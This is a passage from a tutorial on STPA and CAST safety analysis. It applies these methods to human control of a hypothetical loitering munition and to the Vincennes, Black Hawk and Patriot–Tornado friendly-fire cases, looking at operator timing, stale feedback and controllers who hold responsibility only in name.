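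None of these constraints requires a human controller. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because this rules out better ones too early, and "a person must approve every strike" is a solution. C1 does not specify whether an operator, a planner or a program will enforce it, so the analyst has to decide this when drawing the control structure.

### How much is settled before a pilot acts

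Even in an ordinary air strike, the person who releases the weapon may decide very little. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. The pilot flies to within range of the compound but never sees it. The bomb's computer indicates the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or assess whether the attack is lawful.

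*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe NATO's targeting procedure. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets. A joint force commander turns the political aims into military ones. Intelligence staff study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, which can take months. They then select possible targets and check whether the information about them is still correct. Other staff assess whether each target serves the commander's aims and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the results, and the commander approves, suspends or rejects each target. Specialists calculate which weapons would achieve the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians. A unit receives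 the task and plans its flight only after these steps. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work.

In a control structure, this pilot is a controller with a narrow task. The pilot can withhold the bomb, but the pilot's process model of the compound comes entirely from the package. If a clinic has moved into the compound since the staff last checked, nothing in the cockpit will show it. Ekelhof therefore thinks that whether the pilot has meaningful human control may be the wrong question, and asks instead how the military organisation as a whole can ensure control over its targeting decisions.

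The F-16 case applies only partly to the invented munitions, because its planners had approved one compound at known coordinates, while the planners in the example approve a type of vehicle and leave the munitions to find the coordinates. Roorda describes the same difference within NATO's procedure, where staff may have prepared an attack on a particular vehicle at a particular place, or may only have approved a class of vehicles that they still have to find. When they have approved only a class, somebody normally collects more information about each vehicle before attacking it. In the example, the munitions' software and an operator with one image do that work.

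### Controllers in development and procurement

Software engineers and buyers make other decisions years before anyone plans a mission. In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) tried to identify these people by staging a mock British parliamentary inquiry. They wrote a scenario in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt, tested it in a role-play, and then interviewed 18 experts on subjects including procurement, weapons development, military law and robotics. They asked who should answer for the death and what information an inquiry would need to decide.

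The interviews produced a list of eight stages at which people make important decisions. At the first, the Ministry of Defence, its procurement agency and private contractors define a military need and choose a technology to meet it. Engineers then balance general usefulness against reliable performance in a specific task, and record the known limits of the design. Others decide what the operator's screen will show. Testers choose the trial conditions, including how to simulate an adversary. The procurement agency decides how many weapons to buy and how much to spend on training and maintenance, while a group of experts carries out the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The last three stages are deployment, engagement, and the reporting of performance to commanders, buyers and makers.

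This list of decisions and the bodies involved in them is a good starting point for a diagram, but a control structure also has to show which body can overrule another and what each one learns after a decision. Contractors appear at six of the eight stages, including the definition of the need. At each of the six, an analyst has to find out whether the contractor is giving advice, making the decision or carrying out another body's decision, because an arrow can point down to a company at one stage and up from it at another.

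### Is it too permissive to count planners?

A diagram with this many people on it can suggest that a weapon is under firm human control even if nobody can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* raises this objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which locates meaningful human control in the planning of an attack. They accept that this may work for targets that staff have identified and mapped in advance, but reject it for targets that the weapon finds along the way, especially where civilians live. The state owes those civilians a duty of care, which its agents may be unable to fulfil once the weapon is flying. Loitering munitions are the worst case, because the conditions that justified the launch can change during the search.

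Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a different default, under which a person selects each target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions. A gun that defends a ship or a base against incoming missiles might need only a supervisor with a veto, while a weapon that attacks without human involvement after launch would never qualify for an exception. The invented munitions have a supervisor with a veto, but they search for targets in enemy territory, so this proposal would rule them out.

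Roorda gives the best reply, which is that the law of armed conflict governs the effects of an attack and does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. Every weapon has a point after which nobody can change its direct effects. This point is the trigger pull for a sniper, the last moment new instructions can take effect for a cruise missile that accepts them in flight, and the launch for a platform that searches and attacks by itself. Whoever lets the attack pass this point must know the situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, the reliability of the intelligence and the legal and operational requirements, and consider how the situation could change before the weapon takes effect. A commander who is not satisfied has to cancel, wait or tighten the plan, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the search or limiting the attack to objects that look nothing like civilian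 ones.

On this account, planners have control only if they can foresee what matters until the weapon strikes, as they often can over open sea. In the invented example, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the search area in 12 minutes, and the traffic map may be almost six hours old. If the operator cannot stop a strike in time, as the intervals given above suggest, the launch is the point of no return, and the commander does not know enough when making it. Amoroso and Tamburrini are right about this weapon, and Roorda's own test would also rule out the launch, at least until the planners had found a smaller area or a better map. The two sides differ mainly over whether to trust commanders to apply such a test case by case or to bind them by treaty.

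Roorda's reply is weaker against another part of the case for human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini also hold that a moral agent, not a machine, must make decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers. Better planning does not satisfy someone who thinks each such decision needs a person at the moment of attack. An analyst who shares this view has to add to the list of losses that a person is killed without a human having decided to kill them. Human approval of each strike then becomes a constraint, however accurate the software is.

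Planners still belong on the diagram. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves want rules for training and design as well as for use. A planner's box on the diagram means that the planner is supposed to enforce a constraint, and the analyst then has to use the four conditions for control to check whether the planner can.

### From ministry to software

Leveson and Thomas derive the diagram from the constraints. The analyst gives each controller a task, asks what orders the task requires and what the controller has to know to give them, and then looks for feedback that could supply this knowledge. The operator in the example has to stop a munition that is about to hit the wrong vehicle. That takes an abort order, knowledge of what the vehicle is, and therefore some view of it. Applied to the whole organisation, the procedure gives a first draft:

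| Controller | Task | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Decide whether the army may have such a weapon, and for what | Policy, budget, approval | Review findings, incident reports |
| Procurement agency | Turn the constraints into requirements | Contract, acceptance or refusal | Test results, progress reports |
| Test and legal review staff | Establish where the weapon can meet the constraints | Conditions of use | Trial data, design documents |
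| Manufacturer | Build software that recognises radar vehicles | Software, manuals, the 20-second interval before a strike | Fault reports from the army |
| Joint headquarters | Approve the type of target and the acceptable harm to civilians | Rules of engagement, target list | Mission reports, damage assessments |
| Planning staff | Keep the search away from civilians and friendly troops | Search area, 40-minute limit | Traffic map every six hours, positions of friendly units |
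| Unit commander | Decide whether to launch | Launch order | Mission plan, weather report, operator's reports |
| Operator | Stop strikes on the wrong objects | Abort order | Image 5 seconds after a detection |
| Munition software | Find radar vehicles and strike them | Steering, arming, dive | Radar signals, camera data |

In the diagram, the manufacturer and the buyers are beside the headquarters and the operator, not above them, because development and operation are separate hierarchies that join at the ministry and the weapon.

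Beginners often have trouble deciding which way an arrow should point. The image from a munition is feedback, even though it makes the operator act, because the munition has no authority over the operator. The abort order is a control action even if it arrives too late. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not imply obedience. They add that confusing control actions with feedback seldom does much harm, because later steps examine both missing orders and missing feedback.

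The right amount of detail depends on the question the analyst is asking. Leveson and Thomas begin with broad boxes, such as one for a whole flight crew, and divide them later. A sensible rule for the weapon is to divide a box when the people in it might believe different things or give conflicting orders. "Headquarters" can be a single box while the analyst studies the ministry's policy, but intelligence staff and planners need separate boxes once the age of the traffic map matters. Likewise, a single box for all eight munitions hides the possibility that two of them will send the operator images at the same moment. The analyst can add the radio relays between operator and munition later, as long as the arrow between them is labeled with the 5-second delay.

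### Who should take part

An analyst who works only from organisation charts and regulations will draw the structure as its designers intended it. Leveson and Thomas interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers, promise them anonymity, and let them steer the conversation. For a weapon, the interviewees should include operators, maintenance crews, intelligence staff, lawyers, the manufacturer's programmers and liaison officers from allied forces.

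Inviting outsiders to correct the control structure may also help. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a program that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who is entitled to welfare benefits. They drew a first map, based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms, and asked city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to correct it. City staff added the political bodies that commission and approve the program. Civil society groups added ways to complain and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. The ombudsmen added little, but one remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. These contributions helped the researchers find hazards they would have missed using the register alone, such as officials handling complaints one by one without noticing a pattern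 of errors.

The study involved only eight participants and a civilian program, and a ministry of defence will not show its target profiles to campaigners. But outsiders can say which outcomes they cannot accept, or explain how news of a civilian death travels from a village to an official, without access to secret information. Such an explanation could fill a gap, because Ekelhof notes that harm to civilians is often hard to see from the air and that assessing it may require people on the ground. Outsiders may also add to the list of losses. de Troya and colleagues counted a citizen's inability to contest a decision as a loss, along with the wrongful refusal of benefits. The equivalent for the invented munitions would be a strike that nobody can explain to the families of the dead, which is not among the four losses listed above.

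## Finding unsafe orders, weak feedback and missing controllers

The control structure of the loitering munitions shows which orders each person and program can give. In step three of STPA, the analyst asks when each order would be dangerous. In step four, the analyst asks why a controller might give a dangerous order, or why a good order might have no effect.

### Four ways an order can be unsafe

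Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The context matters because hardly any order is dangerous at all times, and engineers would leave such an order out of the design. An abort saves lives when a munition is heading for a bus, but spoils the attack when it is heading for an enemy radar. A controller can go wrong in four ways:

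- It does not give an order that the situation requires.
- It gives an order that does harm in the situation.
- It gives the right order too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
- It stops an action too soon or keeps it up too long.

The last of these applies only to actions that have a duration, such as steering. Leveson and Thomas state that the list is provably complete. Harmful orders include those of the right kind but the wrong size or direction, such as an order that sets a search area in the right place but makes it too large.

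The analyst writes each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type of error, the order, the context and the hazard. An example is "The operator does not send an abort while a munition is diving on a bus, which leads to hazard H1." The context must be the true state of the world. "While the operator believes the bus is a radar vehicle" would be wrong here, because the belief is a possible cause of the missing abort and belongs in step four. Another common mistake is to write the outcome in place of the context, as in "The operator does not abort, and civilians die," which omits when an abort is necessary.

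The table below covers three controllers. Planning staff draw up the search area, but the commander's launch order puts it into effect, so the table treats setting the area as part of that order. H1 is a dive on the wrong object, H2 a dive on a surrendered crew or near too many civilians, H3 a dive close to friendly troops, H4 a munition still armed outside its area or period, and H5 munitions passing over targets they could properly strike.

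| Controller and order | Does not give it | Gives it | Wrong moment or sequence | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition software: dive | Does not dive on a radar vehicle it could properly strike (H5) | Dives on a bus (H1), or on a radar vehicle beside friendly troops (H3) | Starts a dive before checking its position against the edge of the area (H4) | Keeps diving after civilians have come close to the target (H2) |
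| Operator: abort | Sends no abort while a munition dives on a bus (H1) | Aborts a dive on a proper target (H5) | Sends an abort too late to stop a dive on a bus (H1) | Does not apply, because an abort is a single signal |
| Commander: launch into a set area for a set time | Orders no launch although enemy radars stand in an area free of civilians (no hazard listed) | Sets an area that contains a road in civilian use (H1, H2) | Launches before friendly troops have left the area (H3) | Keeps the search going after civilians have started to cross the area (H1, H2) |

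One cell matches no listed hazard. If the commander never launches, the enemy's radars survive, which is a listed loss, but H5 covers only munitions already in the air. The analyst therefore has to widen H5.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping an entry in the table even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when needed. The operator's missing abort should therefore stay in the table, although the planners keep the munitions away from busy roads.

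The analyst can then invert each unsafe control action to get a rule for its controller. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), a tutorial by the handbook's second author, gives a template for each type. For timing errors, the rule is that the controller must give the order within a stated number of seconds of a stated event. Filling in that number for the operator reveals the worst fault in the example.

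### Ten seconds to judge an image

The strike comes 20 seconds after detection. The image takes 5 seconds to reach the operator and the abort order takes 5 seconds to reach the weapon, which leaves 10 seconds for a judgement that takes 15. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* reports a similar limit in a real system, the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators had 10 seconds to veto a computer's solution.

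Several munitions may also detect something at the same moment. If the operator judges the images one after another, the abort for the *n*th image arrives after

5 + 15*n* + 5 = 10 + 15*n* seconds.

Even a single abort therefore arrives after 25 seconds, which is 5 seconds too late. This calculation assumes an attentive operator, a working radio link and no enemy interference. The operator's abort cannot stop any strike, although it looks like a safeguard on the diagram.

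Suppose the manufacturer adds a 30-second hold, so that a munition strikes 50 seconds after detection.

| Alerts at the same moment | Last abort arrives after | Strike at 20 seconds | Strike at 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 seconds | Too late | In time |
| 2 | 40 seconds | Too late | In time |
| 3 | 55 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| 8 | 130 seconds | Too late | Too late |

The hold makes the first two aborts effective but not the third. It would have to last more than 110 seconds to give the operator time to stop all eight munitions. Alternatively, the 30-second hold would be enough if the software allowed no more than two munitions to have a strike pending at once. But the munitions would then have to exchange status data over links that the enemy might jam.

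The operator would have to look at every image to know which was the most doubtful, so could not save time by starting with that one. If the software ranked the images by confidence score, lowest first, the operator would reach the mistakes with the highest scores last.

The result also depends heavily on the 15-second figure. If this is an average, some images will take longer, and STPA uses the worst case. At 20 seconds per image, the second abort arrives after 50 seconds, at the same time as the strike.

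### Tracing an unsafe action to its causes

In step four, the analyst works back from each unsafe control action to the ways it could come about, which Leveson and Thomas call loss scenarios. The analyst looks for four kinds of cause in the controller. Its equipment may fail, as when the operator's screen loses power. Its way of deciding, which for a person means training, experience and procedures, may be poor. For example, a procedure might require the operator to handle images strictly in order of arrival. Another controller may have given it a bad order, such as an instruction to abort only when certain. Or its process model may be wrong, as when the operator mistakes the bus for a radar vehicle.

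When the process model is wrong, the scenario must also explain why. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner's automatic brakes. The computer may fail to apply the brakes on landing because its model still shows the aircraft in the air. No touchdown signal has arrived because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly. Engineers can use this explanation to design for sliding wheels, which they couldn't do if the finding were only "computer error".

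A good order can also fail on its way to the process, so the analyst must trace that path too. Leveson and Thomas would have a security-minded analyst ask, at every point in the loop, how an adversary could forge, alter or block the signal. The enemy might not even need to interfere with the munitions' radio link. Two cheap decoys that fit the target profile would take up the operator's first 30 seconds. If a third munition had detected a bus at the same moment, the order to abort its attack would come too late, even with the hold.

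The search for causes can go on for a long time, and two analysts may stop at different points. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, therefore starts with four broad classes of scenario and adds detail only where a class has no solution yet. For the missing abort, they would be:

- The image clearly shows a bus, but the operator does not abort.
- The image is late, misleading or missing, and the operator does not abort.
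- The operator sends the abort in time, but the munition does not receive it.
- The munition receives the abort but hits the bus anyway, perhaps because it is already too low to turn away.

According to Thomas, this approach has revealed overlooked scenarios in every application over eight years, though it has more rules and takes longer to learn. Its advantage for a weapon is that an analyst cannot easily stop at operator error, because there are still three other classes to examine.

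If the operator fails to act even when the image is clear, the analyst needs to find out why. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis by a US Air Force officer, extends the analysis of human controllers by examining separately whether information is available, whether the person detects it, how they understand the situation, how they decide and how they carry out the decision. It also considers the organisation's influence. An operator with eight images on one screen may never look at the decisive one. A larger screen might help with that, but it wouldn't help an operator who saw the bus and feared a reprimand for wasting a munition.

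### The six-hour-old map

Suppose one of the munitions lacks the hold and hits a bus. An inquiry that starts with the operator will find that the abort could not have arrived in time, and might recommend only adding the hold. But the search area included the road because the planners believed nobody was using it.

The planners' belief came from the six-hourly traffic map. Thomas sorts faulty updates of a process model much as step three sorts faulty orders. The controller may never update the model and so keep an initial assumption, update it wrongly or too late, or stop updating it too soon. The planners update their model too late. They also stop too soon once the munitions are in the air, because they have no order left to give even if a new map arrives during the search.

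Updating the map more often would only partly solve the problem. A bus crosses the search area in 12 minutes, so up to thirty could cross one after another between two updates, and five could still do so if the updates were hourly. Even a map that is perfect at launch will be 40 minutes old by the end of the search. Such a map can show which roads civilians use and at what times of day, so planners can use it to keep the munitions away from regular routes. Because it cannot show whether a bus is on a road now, somebody also has to watch the roads during the search and be able to end it.

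The operator can apply neither remedy, because the operator does not choose the area and has no time to get a better map. The fault lies with the levels above, where planners decide how far to trust the map and headquarters decides how many aircraft and analysts to assign to keeping it current.

### Feedback lost at the design stage: the USS Vincennes

Designers can also omit feedback long before anyone plans a mission. On the USS Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, they left out the rate at which an aircraft's altitude was changing, Regan recounts in the Lieber Institute essay.

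The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes a related gap. The captain and senior officers followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so they had to check a small readout on a console to find it. The captain's own screen was showing the Iranian boats that the ship was fighting.

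One console operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the readout showed a steady climb. Three other crew members also believed it was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently. The captain's air defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed the reports on without checking them. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

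Steve Philipson, who had read the declassified investigation, wrote in the RISKS Digest (1989) that the captain seemed to have several sources for the descent, but that all of them traced back to basically one junior officer. An analyst who sees several feedback arrows entering a box should check whether they come from the same person.

The design may also have contributed to the false military identification. The equipment that queried an aircraft's transponder picked up replies from a distance that an operator had to set, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. An operator had set it on the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and fighters. The investigation's reviewers thought the equipment might have picked up a genuine signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, instead of one from the aircraft the crew was trying to identify.

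It is uncertain whether a better altitude display would have saved the airliner, and the senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the reports of a descent had mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that this information alone would have been decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a shared military airfield, was approaching the ship and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

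The console operator's mistake is another reason for doubt. Crist favoured the explanation that someone under stress who is already sure of an attack may reject data that do not fit. Such a person might misread a rate of change as easily as an altitude. The chairman proposed examining whether to label aircraft "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. This seems the better protection, because the adviser could then have seen the climb without relying on the operator's report. Philipson also thought a clearer display could make such errors less likely, though perhaps no system could work among civilian traffic in a battle without some risk of them.

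The chairman also concluded that the ship's combat system had performed as designed. Under STAMP, that finding does not rule out a flaw in the design. For the loitering munitions, a comparable omission would be an operator's screen with no countdown to the strike. The manufacturer decides whether to include a countdown, and an operator in the field can do little about that decision.

### A test for missing and nominal controllers

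Leveson and Thomas recommend reviewing the controllers' responsibilities for conflicts and gaps, and checking that each controller has the orders and feedback its task requires. An analyst can extend this into a test for every safety constraint. The analyst first identifies who is responsible for enforcing the constraint. If nobody is, the constraint has a missing controller. Otherwise, the analyst checks whether the responsible controller has the authority, feedback, process model and time to enforce it.

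A controller who lacks any of these is nominal, meaning that the controller is responsible for the constraint on paper but cannot enforce it. Here are the results for the draft control structure, before any repairs:

| Constraint | Who has the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Dive only on enemy radar vehicles | Software and operator | The operator is nominal, needing 15 seconds and having 10. The software has the time, but its model is only as good as the target profile |
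| C2, surrender: No dive on a crew that has surrendered | Nobody | Missing |
| C2, bystanders: No dive near more civilians than the commander has accepted | Planning staff | Nominal, with a map up to six hours old and no power to act after launch |
| C3: Keep a minimum distance from friendly troops | Planning staff | Adequate at launch if the reported positions are current, nominal once troops can have moved |
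| C4: Disarm at the edge of the area and at the end of the period | Nobody | Missing. The software could do it, but its only task in the draft is to find and strike |
| C5: Strike radar vehicles that meet all other constraints | Software | Adequate if tests confirm that it recognises them |

No controller is responsible for stopping a strike when a crew surrenders. This gap is easy to overlook because the operator can seem to cover it, but the operator's task is to stop strikes on the wrong objects. A radar vehicle is still the right object when its crew is standing beside it with raised hands. The software would not stop the strike either, because the radar fits the target profile, and the headquarters has only approved a type of target.

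During the search, the unit commander receives the operator's reports and may learn that refugees are entering the area, but the only order assigned to the commander is the launch. The feedback is therefore useless to the commander. An order that nobody can base on feedback is equally useless, and an analyst can find both problems by comparing two columns of the control structure.

Controllers often share a constraint, so the analyst has to test them together as well as separately. In the example, the planners rely on the operator to catch whatever the map misses, and the operator relies on the planners to keep buses rare, but neither can do what the other expects. With a 30-second hold and a limit of two pending strikes, the planners and the operator might together be adequate, because each would do a task the other cannot.

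The test checks whether a controller has the means to act, but a controller who has them may still not use them. The adviser on the Vincennes would have passed. He had the authority to speak up, a correct readout and the training to interpret it, and in Crist's view a quick glance would have been enough. This gap is easier to see with a narrower constraint, that somebody must confirm any report that could change the decision to fire. The chairman recommended this kind of check after the shootdown.

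### Repairs that open new gaps

If a controller is missing, the repair is to assign one, and if a controller exists only in name, the repair is to provide whatever it lacks. But every repair changes the control structure, so the analyst has to repeat the steps for everyone the repair affects.

Suppose the army fills the missing controller's role at no cost by having the operator also look for signs of surrender. If this check adds 5 seconds to each image, the operator needs 20 seconds per image. When two alerts coincide, the second abort then arrives too late even with the 30-second hold, so the operator is again a controller in name only. The army would do better to have the software look for people near the vehicle, if it can do so reliably, or to limit pending strikes to one.

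Each image shows the scene at the moment of detection, so the hold increases the image's age at the time of the strike from 20 seconds to 50. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds and nearly 700 in 50. The hold helps the operator to stop strikes on the wrong object, but it also gives civilians more time to come close to a correctly identified target. A second image shortly before the strike would reduce this risk, but the operator would need time to judge that one too. The hold also gives a radar crew longer to drive away, which makes H5 more likely.

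Problems with authority are just as awkward to fix. If both the operator and the commander can abort, either can act at once when the other is busy. But Leveson and Thomas warn that this arrangement can diffuse responsibility, as each controller assumes the other is dealing with the problem. A single chain of command avoids this but reacts more slowly, and an operator with only seconds to act cannot ask for permission. For the munitions, it makes sense to divide the orders by how quickly they must be given. The operator alone would abort single strikes, and the commander alone could end the whole search, a decision that can take a minute or two.

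To use that order, the commander needs feedback, for instance from a drone watching the roads. Its pictures should go to the commander's staff, not the operator, who has no time for them. But the enemy may notice the drone and hide the radars. If the army then withdraws the drone to protect the mission, the commander still has the authority to end the search but can no longer tell when to use it.

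The captain of the Vincennes had made a repair of this kind before the shootdown. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved the ship's best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat beside him, to get the clearest possible advice while he fought the boats. An inexperienced officer took over as coordinator. Crist considered the change tactically sound, but concluded in hindsight that it had removed a double check on the information coming from the consoles. The chairman's remedy was to have the adviser or the coordinator confirm important reports. Unless the ship's procedures specify which of them does this, each can assume that the other has done it.

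## Reconstructing a fatal error: the Black Hawk and Tornado shootdowns

Before an accident, an analyst has to imagine which orders might do harm. Afterwards everyone knows which order did, and the harder job is to find out why it seemed right to the person who gave it. CAST, the STAMP procedure for accidents that have already happened, serves this purpose. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, lists its nine steps:

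1. Name the system and the hazards involved in the accident.
2. State the safety constraints and requirements that go with those hazards.
3. Draw the control structure as it stood, with each controller's duties, orders and feedback.
4. Establish the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Analyse the loss at the physical level, including the equipment, the people operating it and the safeguards that did not work.
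6. Go up the control structure level by level, and find out how each level allowed or contributed to the poor control below it.
7. Examine communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes over time that moved the system towards danger.
9. Write recommendations.

The chain of events takes up only step four, and most of the work is in step six. For each constraint, the analyst finds out whether anyone was assigned to enforce it. For each harmful decision, the analyst reconstructs what the person knew, what they could not have known and what they believed.

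McCarthy applied Leveson's nine steps to the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado by an American missile battery. Leveson and two colleagues had analysed the Black Hawk shootdown in much the same way before she published the steps. The Black Hawk case better shows what happens when many controllers share one task.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a multinational force kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone in northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the zone, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and both flights were under the control of an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, cites an official's count of more than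 130 mistakes.

The helicopters had entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. They checked in with the AWACS crew, landed at the town of Zakhu, then reported that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The AWACS lost their signals in the mountains. The F-15s had orders to search the zone for hostile aircraft before any other coalition aircraft entered it. The lead pilot detected a low, slow contact on radar and queried its transponder, which should have returned a friendly code. One mode gave no friendly reply, and another showed the right symbol for a second and then stopped.

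The pilot called the AWACS twice. The controllers first had nothing on their screens at that spot, then saw a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian type, and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "tally two", and both pilots fired. The second pilot later testified that he had meant only that there were two helicopters.

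### Who was supposed to be tracking them?

On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. Crews normally left helicopters with the en-route controller throughout. Leveson and colleagues think this habit arose because helicopters usually stayed near the border for a short time, so handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. Nobody had written a procedure for helicopters that would have stopped it. The habit is a small example of the drift Rasmussen described, and it was safe as long as the helicopters stayed near the border.

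On 14 April, the controller for the zone did not know the helicopters were there, and the en-route controller, who did, thought they were still close to the border. The pilots had given their destination by its code name, Lima, but the en-route controller did not know which town that was and did not look it up.

Other duties were just as unclear. The AWACS surveillance staff said they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, the zone's boundary, while the other controllers said that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft anywhere. Air Force regulations supported the second view. A senior officer on the AWACS had to approve any attack on an unidentified aircraft and expected the pilots to ask, but some pilots believed they could decide for themselves when a threat was imminent. The F-15 pilots never asked, and fired before anyone above them could intervene. The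 senior officer had full authority over the attack but lacked the feedback and time to use it, and was therefore a nominal controller.

The AWACS crew were working together for the first time that day. Experienced instructors had come along to tell them how things were really done in the zone, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

### What each of them believed

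The F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone because almost everyone had told them so. Each later piece of information seemed to fit this belief, a pattern that *Fratricide* (Rafferty, Stanton and Walker, 2009) also found using a different method. The pilots had trained with photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground. The helicopters carried extra fuel tanks that day, which none of the photographs showed and which made them look more like Hinds. The helicopter pilots did not know that the zone had its own transponder code and radio frequency.

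The general commanding the operation made the most instructive mistake. He regularly flew as a passenger on the Army helicopters and concluded from what he saw that the AWACS was monitoring them properly. He also flew F-16s and attended the F-16 pilots' briefings, where the helicopters' schedules were part of the daily orders, so he assumed that every squadron received them. But the F-16 squadron had the schedules only because its leader had sought them out, since his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron never flew such missions and had not asked for the schedules. Although the general was unusually close to daily operations, what he saw was unrepresentative, and he had no formal audits to correct his impression.

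### What a chain of events leaves out

The general testified that keeping the helicopter pilots on their original radio frequency had been presented to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks could not receive the fighters' jam-resistant signals. For this arrangement to make sense, the fighter pilots' instructions also had to include the Black Hawks, and they did not. An investigator who followed only the events would find gross mistakes by the fighter pilots and the AWACS crew, and would probably add that the helicopter pilots had stayed on the wrong frequency.

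According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots had complained six months before the accident that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They received new radios after the accident. A reorganisation at the headquarters had also eliminated the post responsible for coordinating the Army and Air Force parts of the operation, and nobody had taken over the work.

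The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) that the official investigators' report had focused on problems of command and control. The systems analysis also connects those problems to events in the cockpit, for example by linking an abolished post to a pilot's not knowing that friendly helicopters were in the area.

The legal proceedings ended with few penalties. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) records that a court-martial acquitted the AWACS senior director, who had supervised the controllers, while another officer received a letter of reprimand and nine others received administrative letters. The threat of prosecution also damaged the evidence. The pilots' explanations changed within a week, once they faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and Leveson and colleagues could not fully establish who had been responsible for tracking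 the helicopters.

### A missile that was an aircraft

Nine years later, on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission. A US Army Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. A symbol on the battery crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery queried the object's friend-or-foe transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the second Tornado as it began its descent, killing the pilot and the navigator.

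The Ministry describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning without proper links to its headquarters. The crew decided to fire, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon that night. But the software had classified the target, and the Army had trained the crew to trust it.

Listing these events is McCarthy's fourth step. In his first step, he defines the system as the prevention of friendly fire between ground-based missiles and friendly aircraft, and names three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of the missiles, nobody identified it correctly, and the battery engaged it. The first hazard is a poor one by the standard of Leveson and Thomas's later handbook, which requires a hazard to be a state that people want to prevent. Aircraft have to fly near the batteries that protect their bases, and McCarthy concedes that removing this hazard would mean giving up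 the mission. If he had written instead that a friendly aircraft was descending towards a battery on a path like a missile's, he would have been led directly to the approach routes.

In the second step, McCarthy derives four constraints. Somebody must identify friendly aircraft as friendly, prevent launches against them, be able to terminate an engagement after a mistaken launch, and coordinate air and ground forces. Terminating the engagement would have been the last chance to save the Tornado, but McCarthy never returns to this constraint, so his analysis does not establish whether the crew could have stopped their missile in flight.

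The control structure of the third step has a joint headquarters in Qatar at the top. Below it, an air command in Saudi Arabia ran the air campaign and oversaw the RAF wing and its aircraft, while a land command in Kuwait commanded the Army's Patriot battalion and its batteries. According to the Ministry, the air command also had "tactical control of all air defence", which overlaps with the land command's authority over the Patriots. McCarthy takes this to mean that the air command did not control the batteries directly. Army and Air Force units had also shared an airspace in 1994 under separate chains of command that met only near the top.

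### One silent transponder

Step five covers the physical level, where two safeguards failed. The Patriot's software misclassified an aircraft as a missile, and nothing corrected the error.

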